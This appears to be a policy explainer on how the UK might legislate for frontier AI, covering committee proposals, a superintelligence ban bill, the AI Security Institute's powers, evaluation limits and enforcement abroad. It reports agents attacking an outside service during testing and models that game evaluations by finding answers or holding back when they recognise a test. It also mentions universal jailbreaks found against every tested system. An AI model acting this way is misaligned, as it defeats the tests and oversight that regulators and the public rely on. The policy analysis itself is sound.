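The committee says safeguards should apply during development, and many of this year's incidents happened before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. In August, Meta disclosed that a security firm had set up a test wrongly, which let one of Meta's models reach the internet and exploit a weakness in an outside service.

Developers would also have to reassess a system after a material change in its abilities, safeguards or use. Suppose a company lets an existing chatbot browse the web and run code. The chatbot could now do far more damage, but a law that covered only new models would not require the company to reassess it.

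The proposed regulator could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service already on sale. The power to pause training would be the hardest to use. The regulator would need a threshold, so that companies knew which training runs it could stop, and a way to find out that a run was under way. Either the company or its computers would also have to be somewhere British officials could enforce an order.

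A UK law could use a training threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the figure in the EU's AI Act. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach it in about 29 days, so an annual inspection could miss the whole run. Monthly reports from data centres would be better, but a report that a customer had rented 10,000 chips would not show whether the customer was training a model or running one for its users. The regulator would have to ask the customer and be able to check the answer.

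The committee accepts that companies based in the United States and China develop most of the advanced models, beyond the UK's legal reach. The power to suspend a service would therefore probably matter more in practice, because the regulator can see that a chatbot is on sale in Britain, and its developer would lose British customers if it were suspended.

The regulator would have to act before an open-weight model is published. That might work for a company in London, but the committee notes that Chinese developers are releasing more and more of these models.

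### Reporting, whistleblowers and liability

Incident reporting is the easiest of the committee's duties to enforce. An Act can name the developer, define an incident and set a deadline in hours. Near misses need more careful drafting, because an agent that tries and fails to open a forbidden file technically counts as one, and a large developer could have thousands a day. Parliament might limit the duty to cases where an agent got past at least one safeguard.

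The regulator would still need to learn of incidents that a company hid. Employees are the most likely source, so whistleblowing matters more than its place at the end of the committee's list suggests. Former employees described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial penalties that discourage staff from speaking up. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 already protects many British workers who report dangers or lawbreaking, and makes protection easier to get when they report to certain official bodies. Parliament could make the new regulator one of those bodies.

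The committee also wants clearer rules on who is responsible when a developer, a software supplier and a customer have all contributed to a harm. Liability could compensate victims and make companies more careful. In a very large disaster, it would be a poor substitute for the other duties, because the damage could exceed everything the developer owns.

### The five approaches

The business committee doesn't think one kind of law will be enough. It proposes five approaches that would support one another:

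1. targeted laws and regulations for known risks
2. a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm
3. a framework of digital rights, with protections and remedies
4. criminal offences for misusing models to do harm
5. international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety

Suppose a criminal uses an AI agent to shut down a chain of pharmacies and steal customers' records. A targeted rule might have required the developer to test the agent's hacking capabilities. If the agent used a method that no rule covered, the general duty could still apply. Digital rights might help those customers, and criminal law would apply to the criminal. If the developer was abroad, the UK might need an international convention to get another government's help.

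No developer can guarantee that nobody will use its model to do harm, so the general duty would need a limit, such as the "reasonably practicable" test that already applies to employers.

### Rules for every use of AI

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a much broader AI bill that would cover every kind of system and impose heavier duties for riskier ones, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. A program that helps people shop or plan a party would be subject to few obligations. A system with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use it. Every company in the supply chain would have to identify and address risks according to its role. Organisations would also have to tell people when, and for what purpose, they were using AI in ways that significantly affected them.

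The Joint Committee would ban some uses of AI, including subliminal techniques and software that infers people's emotions. It would also ban very powerful systems that risk causing widespread and very serious harm, including by escaping human control. The government would consult the public on the exact list. The committee wants the bill to give full effect to the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the UK has signed but not ratified.

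This plan suits AI with a known use. Officials can find a company that sells software for sifting job applications and ask for evidence that the software treats applicants fairly. A general-purpose model is harder to classify, because people may use the same model to plan a party or to sift applications. The Joint Committee proposes to grade models as well as the systems that companies build on them, so a frontier model could be high-risk even if most people used it for something trivial. Somebody would still have to decide which of its abilities made it high-risk.

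Lord Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill also covered AI in general. It would have created an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators, look for gaps and accredit independent auditors. Ministers would have had to make regulations requiring any business that developed, deployed or used AI to appoint an AI officer and allow audits. Companies that trained models would have had to give the authority a record of the third-party data they used.

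The Lords passed an earlier version of the bill in May 2024, but that year's general election stopped it. The second version lapsed when the session ended in 2026, and UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists no stage after its first reading. The requirement to have an officer is easy to enforce because it is easy to check whether a business has one. But unless ministers exempted small businesses, it would also apply to a hairdresser who wrote emails with a chatbot. The bill also gave nobody a specific power to stop a dangerous training run.

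### Alex Sobel's ban on superintelligence

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced his Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI wrote it with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The details here come from ControlAI's published draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, and the version before Parliament may differ.

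The draft defines a superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can overpower or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Nobody can safely test whether a system could defeat the army, so the draft regulates three kinds of warning sign, which it calls "precursors".

First, the draft would let the Home Secretary designate data centres and other suppliers of computing power, which would have to record who used it, how much and, as far as they knew, for what. Any supplier that suspected a customer of breaking the law would have to report it. These duties would largely solve the problem of finding training runs. The draft is less clear about developers that use their own data centres, because the customer records cover only computing power supplied to someone else.

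The draft also covers four skills: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. It applies only if the system can use these skills without meaningful human direction. The Home Secretary would set precautions to stop developers from materially improving them, and would have to review the reasoning behind the precautions at least every six months.

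Automated AI research is the third, and an individual who intentionally pursued it could face life imprisonment. AI companies already use AI to build their next models, as the institute told Burnham in November. They could stay within the law if a person approved the aims and methods before each important stage of the work, but a court would have to decide how closely that person had to examine them.

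A developer could also commit an offence through recklessness. If its work had materially improved one of the four skills, the court would presume a substantial risk that it was helping to create superintelligence. Prosecutors would normally still have to show that the developer had failed to consider that risk properly, or had gone ahead despite it, when a reasonable developer would not have. If the developer had also broken the Home Secretary's precautions in a way connected with the risk, that would prove recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary. Frontier models have improved so quickly at hacking that almost any company training one in Britain could trigger the presumption.

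The draft's enforcement powers are strong. Inspectors could enter business premises, demand access to an AI system and test it without letting the developer watch. The Home Secretary could suspend an activity on reasonable suspicion of a breach. She could also issue an emergency direction to a company that had broken no rule. The direction would last six months, and she would have to give Parliament reasons for renewing it. The draft contains no special right of appeal, although a company could ask a court for judicial review. A developer with worldwide turnover of £10 billion could be fined £1 billion, plus up to about £1.4 million for each day the offence continued.

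Some of the drafting needs work. The provision that sets the fine for ignoring the precautions cites the wrong subsection, one about the Home Secretary's own reviews. The offences would take effect three months after the bill became law, but the Home Secretary would have six months to set up the scheme that protects people who report their own accidents.

Bloomington, Indiana, considered a simpler ban that would have been hard to enforce. Its council voted 7–0 to ban superintelligence, but the mayor, Kerry Thomson, announced in November that she would veto the ordinance. Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026) reports that she asked how the city would identify violations and what authority it had to act on them, and worried that it might have to monitor private digital activity. The ordinance's author conceded that it was unenforceable. Sobel's bill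 addresses most of Thomson's questions for work done in the UK, but its offences do not cover activity carried out wholly abroad.

More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill, but he declined (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Sobel argues that the bill would make ministers confront the threat, and that AI safety must be part of the UK's G20 presidency in 2027 because any delay in international talks makes a loss of control more likely.

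The bill's second reading was listed for Friday 13 November, but it is unclear whether MPs debated it. Private members' bills share a few Friday sittings each year, and when time runs out, one MP can block a bill for the day by shouting "object". Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* says such bills very rarely become law.

| Proposal | What it covers | Main duties | Powers to stop | Position in early December 2026 |
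|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business committee | Designated high-risk systems | Give testers access, prove safety claims, report incidents | Pause training, block a release, suspend a service | Government reply due in January |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | All AI, according to risk | Due diligence, disclosure, approval for high-risk systems | Block or withdraw systems; outright bans | Reply was due by 14 November |
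| Lord Holmes's bill | Any business that makes or uses AI | Appoint an AI officer, allow audits, record training data | None specified | Lapsed |
| Alex Sobel's bill | Superintelligence and its precursors | Take set precautions; computing suppliers keep records | Suspension notices, emergency directions | No government support |

### Which models should the law cover?

Parliament could decide which models the law covers by the computing power used to train them, by what they can do, or by how much money their developers make. Suppose a large developer trains a new general-purpose model, and a start-up with £2 billion from investors and no customers does the same. A third company, with five employees, downloads an open-weight model and cheaply trains it to be very good at hacking.

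A revenue threshold would cover only the large developer. Revenue is easy to check, and the threshold spares small firms some paperwork, but a company's revenue has little to do with how dangerous its models are. A computing threshold would also cover the start-up. A company can estimate the computing power for a training run before it begins, so only this one of the three measures gives a regulator reliable warning. But it would miss the five-person firm, and as training methods improve, companies will need less computing power to build equally dangerous models.

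Only a capability threshold would catch all three. It is closest to what people worry about, but the developer has to build the model before anyone can test it. A company might also avoid looking for a dangerous ability if finding one would bring new duties. And a model that detects that it is being tested might perform below its actual ability.

The law would probably work best if it used more than one measure. A developer planning a run above a set amount of computing power could have to notify the regulator. Dangerous abilities in a model of any size could trigger the heavier duties, and revenue could determine the fees. The regulator would also need the power to designate a small model that turned out to be dangerous, since its developer would not have had to notify anyone.

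Ministers should be able to change the computing threshold without a new Act. A bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligence would initially set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations and have an official adjust it every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bill would also pause all training above the threshold until a new government department was fully staffed, so slow recruitment could prolong the pause.

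### The case for waiting

The government says existing law already covers much of AI, and some regulators agree. Mary-Ann Stephenson of the equality commission said ministers should first fund existing regulators properly, Computer Weekly reported. More funding would help with discrimination, but it would not give regulators the power to demand an unreleased frontier model, which none of them has.

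In a written answer of December 2025, published on Parallel Parliament, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence, but that the possibility had to be taken seriously. That uncertainty is a good reason to hesitate over a ban with life sentences, but a much weaker reason to delay incident reporting or access for testers. Both would be useful whether or not superintelligence arrives, and would give ministers some of the evidence they lack.

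The law could quickly become out of date because, as Ludlam and colleagues point out, companies keep updating AI products and never reach a final version. Both committees' proposals would partly address this. The Joint Committee would put broad principles in the Act and the detail in codes, although codes can also be slow, as Ofcom's were. The business committee would require reassessment after a material change.

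That delay may be the best argument for starting soon. A law firm quoted earlier does not expect the next parliamentary session to begin before late 2027. If ministers introduced a bill then, Parliament took a year to pass it, and the regulator needed 17 months to write a code, as Ofcom did, the detailed rules would be ready in 2030. Ministers could save time by introducing the bill in the current session and writing the simplest duties into the Act.

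Cost is another objection, especially for smaller companies. The business committee replies that people and businesses will be slow to adopt AI they do not trust, and calculates from OECD estimates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. That figure is the top of a range whose bottom would be less than a third of it, and nobody has shown how much of the growth depends on a safety law. The Tony Blair Institute (2024) likewise argued that well-designed regulation could speed up adoption by encouraging investment and public trust. A narrow law would at least spare most firms the cost. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a supporter of a ban argued for targeting only the most powerful systems.

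Developers might respond to a British law by launching elsewhere first, or by giving the institute less than they do now. In July Narayan told MPs that the institute had early access to recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. That was a good argument for the voluntary system until the access lapsed in September. A legal duty to provide access might annoy companies that cooperate willingly, but without one the UK could not require them to continue when they stopped.

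Finally, ministers prefer international rules. When they rejected the proposed emergency power to shut down AI systems, the Cabinet Office said that blocking access in Britain would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to Mondaq (2026). This is also true of many British safety laws. A ban on selling dangerous toys in Britain still protects British children, even though factories abroad can keep making them. But a domestic law would do very little against a foreign model that attacks British computers from abroad.

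The business committee wants ministers to seek international agreement without delaying safeguards at home. It says they should publish their aims for the UK's G20 presidency, including model access and incident reporting, within three months. The G20 leaders meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, so waiting for their agreement would delay those safeguards by almost a year, and Donald Trump may refuse to sign.

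### What ministers have said so far

The government has ruled out Sobel's ban but not all legislation. It told reporters that the ban was not the "right approach" but that it was exploring narrower action on national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Narayan has also said that legislation could eventually be part of the answer on testing.

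Ministers do not appear to have replied to the Joint Committee, although their reply was due by 14 November. The government normally has two months to answer a select committee, so its response to the business committee is due by about 18 January 2027.

Some in the industry are also asking for rules. In a November essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation that included risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development, IBTimes UK reported. Anthropic would have to obey such a law, but it might also gain if less careful rivals had to spend as much on safety as it does.

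The business committee's list also includes two of Burnham's guardrails, incident reporting and independent checks. Downing Street presented both as matters for governments to agree on internationally, while the committee wants Parliament to require them of companies in the UK.

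## Could the institute set binding standards, and should it?

Parliament could give the AI Security Institute the power to set and enforce binding standards. A better plan would have the institute write the technical part of each standard and a separate regulator enforce it. The institute's scientists could then keep working closely with developers, and the people who test a model would not also decide whether to fine its developer.

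### Powers for a minister or for the institute

An Act could give the powers to a minister, and the institute's officials could then use them in the minister's name. The legal basis is a wartime case, *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), in which a food company objected that a civil servant had made the decision to requisition its factory. The Court of Appeal ruled that ministers have too many functions to perform them all personally, so an official's decision counts in law as the minister's, and the minister answers to Parliament for it.

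The Carltona principle does not apply if Parliament intended the minister to decide personally, and courts sometimes infer that intention when the legislation does not state it. In 1973 a junior minister signed the order that detained Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, without trial. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that the Secretary of State should have considered the case himself, and it quashed Adams's convictions for trying to escape. An Act that let a minister block the release of an AI model should therefore state whether officials can do so on the minister's behalf.

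It should also name the right minister. Acts usually give powers to "the Secretary of State", but the institute is in the Cabinet Office, which the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster normally runs, and the Chancellor is not a Secretary of State. A government amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, listed by UK Parliament, would let the Chancellor use one group of national security powers too.

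Another amendment in the list would let ministers order providers of essential services to stop using a supplier's product that creates a national security risk. If both amendments became law, the institute's officials might prepare an order requiring a water company to remove an unsafe AI agent. The order would bind the water company but not the agent's developer.

Alternatively, Parliament could make the institute a statutory body with its own powers, like Ofcom, which would give it more independence. A minister can overrule officials who act in her name or decide not to publish their findings, but she could direct a statutory body only as far as its Act allowed, and closing it would normally take another Act. She would probably still choose its board and set its budget, so it would still be open to political pressure.

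A developer could ask a court for judicial review whether a minister or the institute had blocked its model. The court would consider whether the decision was lawful, fair and rational, but it would not normally repeat the scientific work. The developer might argue that the minister had ignored the institute's advice or was really trying to gain an advantage in trade talks, or that the same people at the institute had written the test, run it and judged the result. Parliament could also create a fuller right of appeal, like the one that lets a company fined by the Information Commissioner ask a tribunal to look at the facts again.

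A statutory footing does not necessarily give a body any power over companies. The Law Commission has had one since 1965, but it can only recommend changes to the law. In January 2025 the government promised the institute a statutory footing to strengthen its "voluntary collaboration role", according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Earlier media reports said ministers planned to move the institute out of its department and make companies' voluntary commitments binding, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. Ministers could have kept their 2025 promise without making those commitments binding.

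### How other expert bodies make their findings count

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has a lot of influence over cyber security rules but does not fine anyone. Its Cyber Assessment Framework breaks good security into about 40 outcomes, such as letting only authorised people into important systems, and describes what an assessor would see if an organisation had achieved each one. Regulators decide which outcomes to expect in their own sectors. The Drinking Water Inspectorate uses the framework to assess water companies, and can take enforcement action against a company whose security is too weak.

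The NCSC also helped write the technical content of the security code for telecoms companies. Ministers issued the code in 2022 under the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, and Ofcom enforces the duties behind it. A company can depart from the code, but Ofcom can require an explanation, and can fine the company up to 10% of its turnover if it has broken its duties. So the NCSC supplies the expertise, ministers take political responsibility and Ofcom handles enforcement.

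The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has more direct influence. It assesses whether new treatments are worth their cost. If it recommends one in a "technology appraisal", the NHS in England must normally fund it within three months. NICE does not punish an NHS body that refuses, but a patient can ask a court to enforce the duty.

NICE's clinical guidelines are advisory but have some legal weight. In 2014 the High Court ruled that a local NHS body in Kent could not reject a guideline merely because it disagreed with NICE about the science. An AI law could similarly require a regulator to follow the institute's findings or give good reasons for not doing so.

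NICE also shows that a statutory body does not always set its own limits. It had long treated £20,000 to £30,000 per additional year of healthy life as the normal limit for good value. In December 2025 ministers agreed to raise that range to £25,000–£35,000 as part of a medicines deal with the United States. Whether the NHS should pay more for drugs and how much AI risk the public should accept are both political questions, but few people would be reassured by a safety limit that ministers can change in trade talks.

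The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes standards that bind people only when a law or contract adopts them. American defence contractors, for example, must follow its rules for protecting sensitive information because their contracts require it. In 2024 Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million to settle government claims that it had not met NIST security requirements in its contracts with the Defense Department and NASA.

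The EU's AI Office has a much wider role. It organised the drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose models, and it can test those models and lead enforcement. A panel of independent scientists can send it a formal alert about a dangerous model. Because the same office tests models and leads enforcement, officials do not have to pass a case to another body before acting. However, they also have to enforce the rules against companies they consulted about the code.

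### Three designs for the UK

The institute could become the regulator, or it could become a technical authority, an expert body that advises on or writes requirements for another body to enforce. It could also remain a tester but gain a legal right to access models.

| Design | If a developer refuses access | If a model does badly in a test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute as regulator | The institute orders access and can fine the developer | The institute can block or suspend the model | The institute judges its own tests |
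| Institute as technical authority | The regulator orders access and can fine the developer | The institute reports; the regulator decides | Two bodies need technical staff |
| Institute as tester with a right of access | The institute asks a court to order access | The institute tells the developer and ministers | Nobody gains a power to stop the model |

The campaign group ControlAI has argued for the first design. In a policy brief, it proposed making the institute an independent regulator that could enforce safety standards for frontier models. It also said the government had already promised to turn the institute from an advisory body into a statutory one. That promise, made in 2025, did not include enforcement powers. ControlAI later wrote a superintelligence bill that gives the main powers to the Home Secretary instead.

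Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed a version of the first design as an amendment to the Cyber Bill. According to a list of amendments that UK Parliament published in August, he wanted the institute to set standards for certain frontier systems, inspect them and order developers to fix or suspend any that did not comply. It could use these powers only if a system posed a material risk to the networks behind essential services. That would cover a model that could shut down a power station, but perhaps not one that could help someone make a biological weapon without attacking a network. The amendment left the appeals procedure to later regulations.

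The House of Commons business committee favours the second design. It wants a new regulator, which the Society for Computers and Law describes as "distinct from AISI". The committee says companies and the public are entitled to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and how to challenge them. It also wants to protect the voluntary cooperation and access to talent that the institute's work has depended on.

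The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group that studies data and AI, called for a dedicated regulator in July 2026. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that this regulator would compel developers to provide models for testing, would set conditions for their release and would intervene when it identified harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute praised the AI Security Institute's technical ability but said its work was disconnected from regulatory action. The proposal fits the second design best, although Parliament could also create a dedicated regulator by giving the AI Security Institute new powers.

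The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a single independent body with the power to write codes and impose sanctions, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. That body would oversee all kinds of AI, not just frontier models.

Lord Tarassenko, an engineer and independent crossbench peer, proposed three amendments on the institute's statutory powers, Mondaq reports. One that he had tabled by late August would require "relevant digital service providers" that rely on AI to follow guidance from the institute, as well as the Information Commission, when managing security risks. That term currently covers online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing companies.

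This is a modest version of the second design, because the institute would write guidance and the Information Commission would enforce the underlying duty. It could be useful, for example, if a cloud company used an AI agent to manage its servers. But it would apply to companies mainly as users of AI, so a developer that offered none of those services would not have to follow the guidance.

The government has not chosen any of the three designs. A minister told the Lords that regulators in each sector were "best placed to know what those risks are", according to Westminster Brief. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would consider regulation to require testing before release if it became the right way to keep people safe, according to ITPro's *Reports*. Such regulation would be closest to the third design.

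Narayan sounded firmer in October, when he said "we will legislate wherever necessary". The Ada Lovelace Institute's Nuala Polo replied that his announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", IT Pro reported. The Cyber Bill's AI clause, which the government proposed a week later, does not give the institute a right to test models before release.

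The third design would be the quickest to set up, and it would have helped in September, when the institute lost early access to American models. But oliritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the institute can only advise a developer to reduce a serious risk, and a right of access would not change that.

### Would developers still cooperate?

Developers currently give the institute some help that would be hard to require by law. An Act could require them to provide a model with its hacking filters switched off, like the ones the institute tested in July, but it could not easily make their engineers volunteer that a different test would reveal more.

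Companies seem to value the relationship. Rob Sherman, a policy executive at Meta, told MPs and peers in February that the institute was "a global thought leader" in the technical side of AI governance, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. He might have praised the institute less if it had the power to fine Meta.

Separating investigation from regulation, as the UK does in aviation, could protect this kind of openness. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why aircraft crash so that others can prevent further accidents, and does not assign blame. A separate body, the Civil Aviation Authority, regulates airlines. Pilots and engineers have more reason to be frank with investigators who cannot take away their licences.

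But the second design would not fully protect the institute's relationships, because developers would know that a bad test result could reach the regulator. Parliament could reduce the problem by separating compulsory tests from voluntary research. Test results would go to the regulator, while researchers could normally keep what they learned from voluntary projects confidential. Serious dangers would have to be an exception. For example, a researcher who discovered that a model on public sale could take over hospital networks could not reasonably keep that from the regulator to stay on good terms with the developer.

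The argument from trust is also weaker than it was a year ago. Despite good relations, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, and the White House asked companies to withhold other models. A legal duty might make some conversations less open, but the institute would no longer depend on goodwill for access to models.

### Who should judge the tests?

Suppose the institute wrote a test, advised a developer on how to pass it and then approved the model. If the model later helped someone attack a bank, the institute would have a reason to defend the test, because admitting it was inadequate would mean admitting the approval was a mistake. A separate regulator could ask more freely whether the test had missed something.

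Britain has previously separated conflicting roles after a disaster. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea led to 167 deaths. The Department of Energy had been responsible for both encouraging oil production and regulating offshore safety. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended giving the safety work to the Health and Safety Executive, and the government did so.

The comparison supports keeping AI regulation away from officials whose job is to promote AI, but it is weaker evidence against combining testing with enforcement. The Health and Safety Executive has employed scientists, written codes and prosecuted companies for decades. If Parliament made the institute a regulator, it could put testers and enforcement staff under different managers and let companies appeal to an independent tribunal.

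Staffing is the best argument for a single body. Few people can design a good test of a frontier model, and a new regulator would have to compete with both the institute and AI companies to hire them.

More money would help. In October the government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If ministers spread this over three years, it would raise the institute's annual budget of roughly £80 million by about half.

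Under the second design, the regulator would mostly need lawyers, investigators and case managers, with enough technical staff to understand the institute's evidence and notice when it was weak. It would not need to duplicate the institute's laboratories, and it could borrow the institute's scientists for difficult cases. Making the institute the regulator would avoid some of this expense, but its researchers would spend part of their time preparing cases and defending decisions in court.

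### Can a test give a pass or a fail?

The institute's tests can show that a model is dangerous, but not that it is safe. If a model fails to break into a test network, it may be incapable of the attack, or the testers may have given it the wrong tools or too little time.

The number of attempts matters too. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, testers would need to see about 300 failures in a row. That may be practical for a five-minute test, but it would be expensive for a two-day one.

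Setting a pass mark for safeguards would also be difficult. The institute found a way round the protections of every system it tested, so a rule requiring safeguards to withstand every attempt would currently ban them all. Regulations could instead require safeguards to withstand testing for a set time. According to the UK government, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak increased roughly 40-fold between model generations. But the measured time depends on the testers' skill, and once someone has published a jailbreak, other people can copy it in seconds.

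Models may also cheat, which is the institute's term for going beyond their task or breaking the rules they have been given. Mondaq reports that the institute's research suggests more capable models could cheat in ways that are more harmful and harder to detect. A model might score well by finding the answers in the test environment, or score misleadingly low by recognising the test and holding back. Either would make the score a poor basis for a legal decision unless testers also examined how the model had reached it.

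Tests go out of date quickly, too. On 22 October governments and companies shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. A test network that used PHP could have become much easier to attack overnight without any change to the network or the model under test. If regulations described that network in detail, testers might have to keep using it until ministers could amend the regulations.

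Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, proposed an amendment that would be especially hard to apply. The institute would have to approve certain AI products before anyone could offer them in the UK, and approval would require a demonstration that the product could not cross a series of "red lines", including evading human oversight and deceiving people on a large scale. No finite set of tests can prove that a model could never deceive people on a large scale, so the institute could approve almost nothing if it took the wording literally. If it asked only for reasonable evidence, it would have to decide for itself how much risk to allow.

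The law uses imperfect limits in other fields. Some drivers are unsafe even below the drink-drive limit, for example, but the limit is useful because breath-testing machines give fairly consistent results. But two laboratories testing the same AI model may disagree because one has better software or more patient testers. The institute could reduce these differences by publishing how many attempts testers should make, which tools the model should have and how long each attempt should last. It should keep some details secret so that developers can't train their models to pass.

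For now, a dangerous test result should trigger restrictions, but a good result should not count as proof of safety. If a model completed a serious simulated attack, the developer would have to add safeguards and pass another test before release. The developer would still have a general duty to take precautions even if the model did not complete the attack. Rules on access, record-keeping and incident reports do not depend on evaluation science.

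### One standard, from test to fine

Suppose Parliament adopts the second design. Ministers write regulations that bar developers from offering the public any model that can take over a hospital's network without human help, and Parliament approves them.

The institute then writes the test. Its scientists build a copy of a hospital network and specify 50 attempts to take it over, using the version of the model that customers would get, with its safeguards on. One complete takeover counts as a failure. The regulator consults developers and hospitals, then puts the method into a code of practice with the minister's consent. The code lets the institute update the network every few months so that the test does not depend on old weaknesses.

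A developer gives the institute access to a new model eight weeks before its planned release. The model takes over the network in four of the 50 attempts. The institute sends its results to the regulator and the developer, with records of what the model did in each attempt.

The developer objects that a real hospital would have alarms to warn its staff. The objection is reasonable, so the institute adds alarms and repeats the test. This time the model succeeds twice. The regulator considers both sets of results and the developer's comments, decides that the model exceeds the limit and prohibits its release.

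The developer improves its safeguards, and the model then fails in all 50 attempts. The model's true success rate could still be almost 6%, so the regulator at first allows its release only to approved customers and requires the developer to watch for attacks. If nothing worrying happens in the next two months, the regulator will consider a wider release.

Now suppose the developer had ignored the prohibition and released the model to everyone. The regulator could suspend the service in the UK and fine the developer without waiting for a hospital to be attacked. It would only have to prove that the prohibition was valid and that the developer had broken it. If Parliament had copied the limit in the Online Safety Act, the fine could be up to 10% of the developer's worldwide revenue.

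The developer could appeal to a tribunal. The institute's scientists would give evidence about the test, and the developer could call its own experts to criticise it. The tribunal might cancel the fine if, for example, the regulator had relied on a version of the test that the institute had already withdrawn as unreliable.

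## Can the UK enforce rules on developers based abroad?

The UK can enforce rules on foreign developers that want British customers, and it can collect fines from those with money in the country. It has little hold over a developer that has neither. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, so any British AI law would depend on the answers to three questions:

1. Does the Act apply to what a company does abroad?
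2. Can the regulator collect a fine?
3. Would the company rather leave the British market than obey?

### Writing a law that applies abroad

Parliament can pass laws about what anyone does anywhere. The constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings gave the example of an Act that banned smoking in the streets of Paris. British courts would have to apply it, but the French police would ignore it.

Judges assume that an Act applies only within the UK unless Parliament shows otherwise. In 2017 the Serious Fraud Office gave an executive of KBR, an American engineering company, a written demand for documents while she was in London for a meeting. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that KBR did not have to hand over documents it held abroad, because Parliament had not extended the power to foreign companies in its position. An AI regulator could have the same trouble getting test records from a developer in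 California, so an AI Act should state that its powers cover foreign developers and the records they hold abroad.

The Online Safety Act applies to a foreign service that has a significant number of UK users or targets the UK. It also covers some services that people in the UK can use and that pose a material risk of significant harm to them. According to Taylor Wessing's *4chan and kiwifarms plead the first the fourth and the fifth amendments* (2025), the Act has no "country of origin" rule, so it covers many American services with no physical presence in Britain. A similar test would cover a chatbot with British subscribers. A model that an American company uses only in its own laboratory has no British users, so Parliament would need a different test to cover it, perhaps based on the risk of serious harm in the UK.

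Disputes over whether UK law applies to a foreign company can last years. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, £7.5 million for collecting pictures of people in Britain from the internet. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023, partly because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal decided that British data protection law did apply.

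### Collecting a fine

By 6 October 2026, Ofcom had issued 31 fines totalling more than £7 million to 11 providers under the Online Safety Act. Only two providers had paid, a combined £135,000, according to *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's online safety director to a Lords committee. That is less than 2% of the total, although at least one provider was appealing and another still had time to pay.

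If a company has assets in the UK, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send in bailiffs. If it has none, Ofcom has to find assets or people abroad and hope a foreign court recognises the British judgment. Griffiths wrote that some providers had deliberately made this difficult, for example by registering where companies have to disclose little about themselves. Most of the services Ofcom pursued first were small and based overseas.

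The American message board 4chan has refused to pay fines of £20,000 and £520,000. The larger one, from March 2026, was mainly for failing to stop children from seeing pornography. In August 2025, 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in Washington, claiming its demands violated their constitutional rights. A judge dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 because Ofcom had foreign sovereign immunity, which generally protects governments from lawsuits in other countries' courts (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*).

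Ofcom's victory may not help it collect any money. According to The Straits Times' *US court dismisses 4chan's case against Britain's media regulator*, the judge said the forums were trying to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". If Ofcom tried to collect in America, the forums could use those courts to defend themselves. Preston Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, quotes other passages from the judgment. American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and are not always required to enforce foreign penalties.

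Byrne is 4chan's lawyer, and these remarks did not decide the case. But the remark about penalties is a problem for an AI regulator. A developer fined for hiding an escaped agent might struggle to argue that the fine violated its freedom of speech, but could still object that the fine was a foreign penalty. English courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' penalties too.

The UK can enforce rules on the biggest AI developers more easily than on 4chan. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all have offices there. Their British subsidiaries are legally separate from their parent companies, so an AI Act would have to specify when the regulator could recover a parent's fine from a subsidiary. The Online Safety Act allows this in some circumstances.

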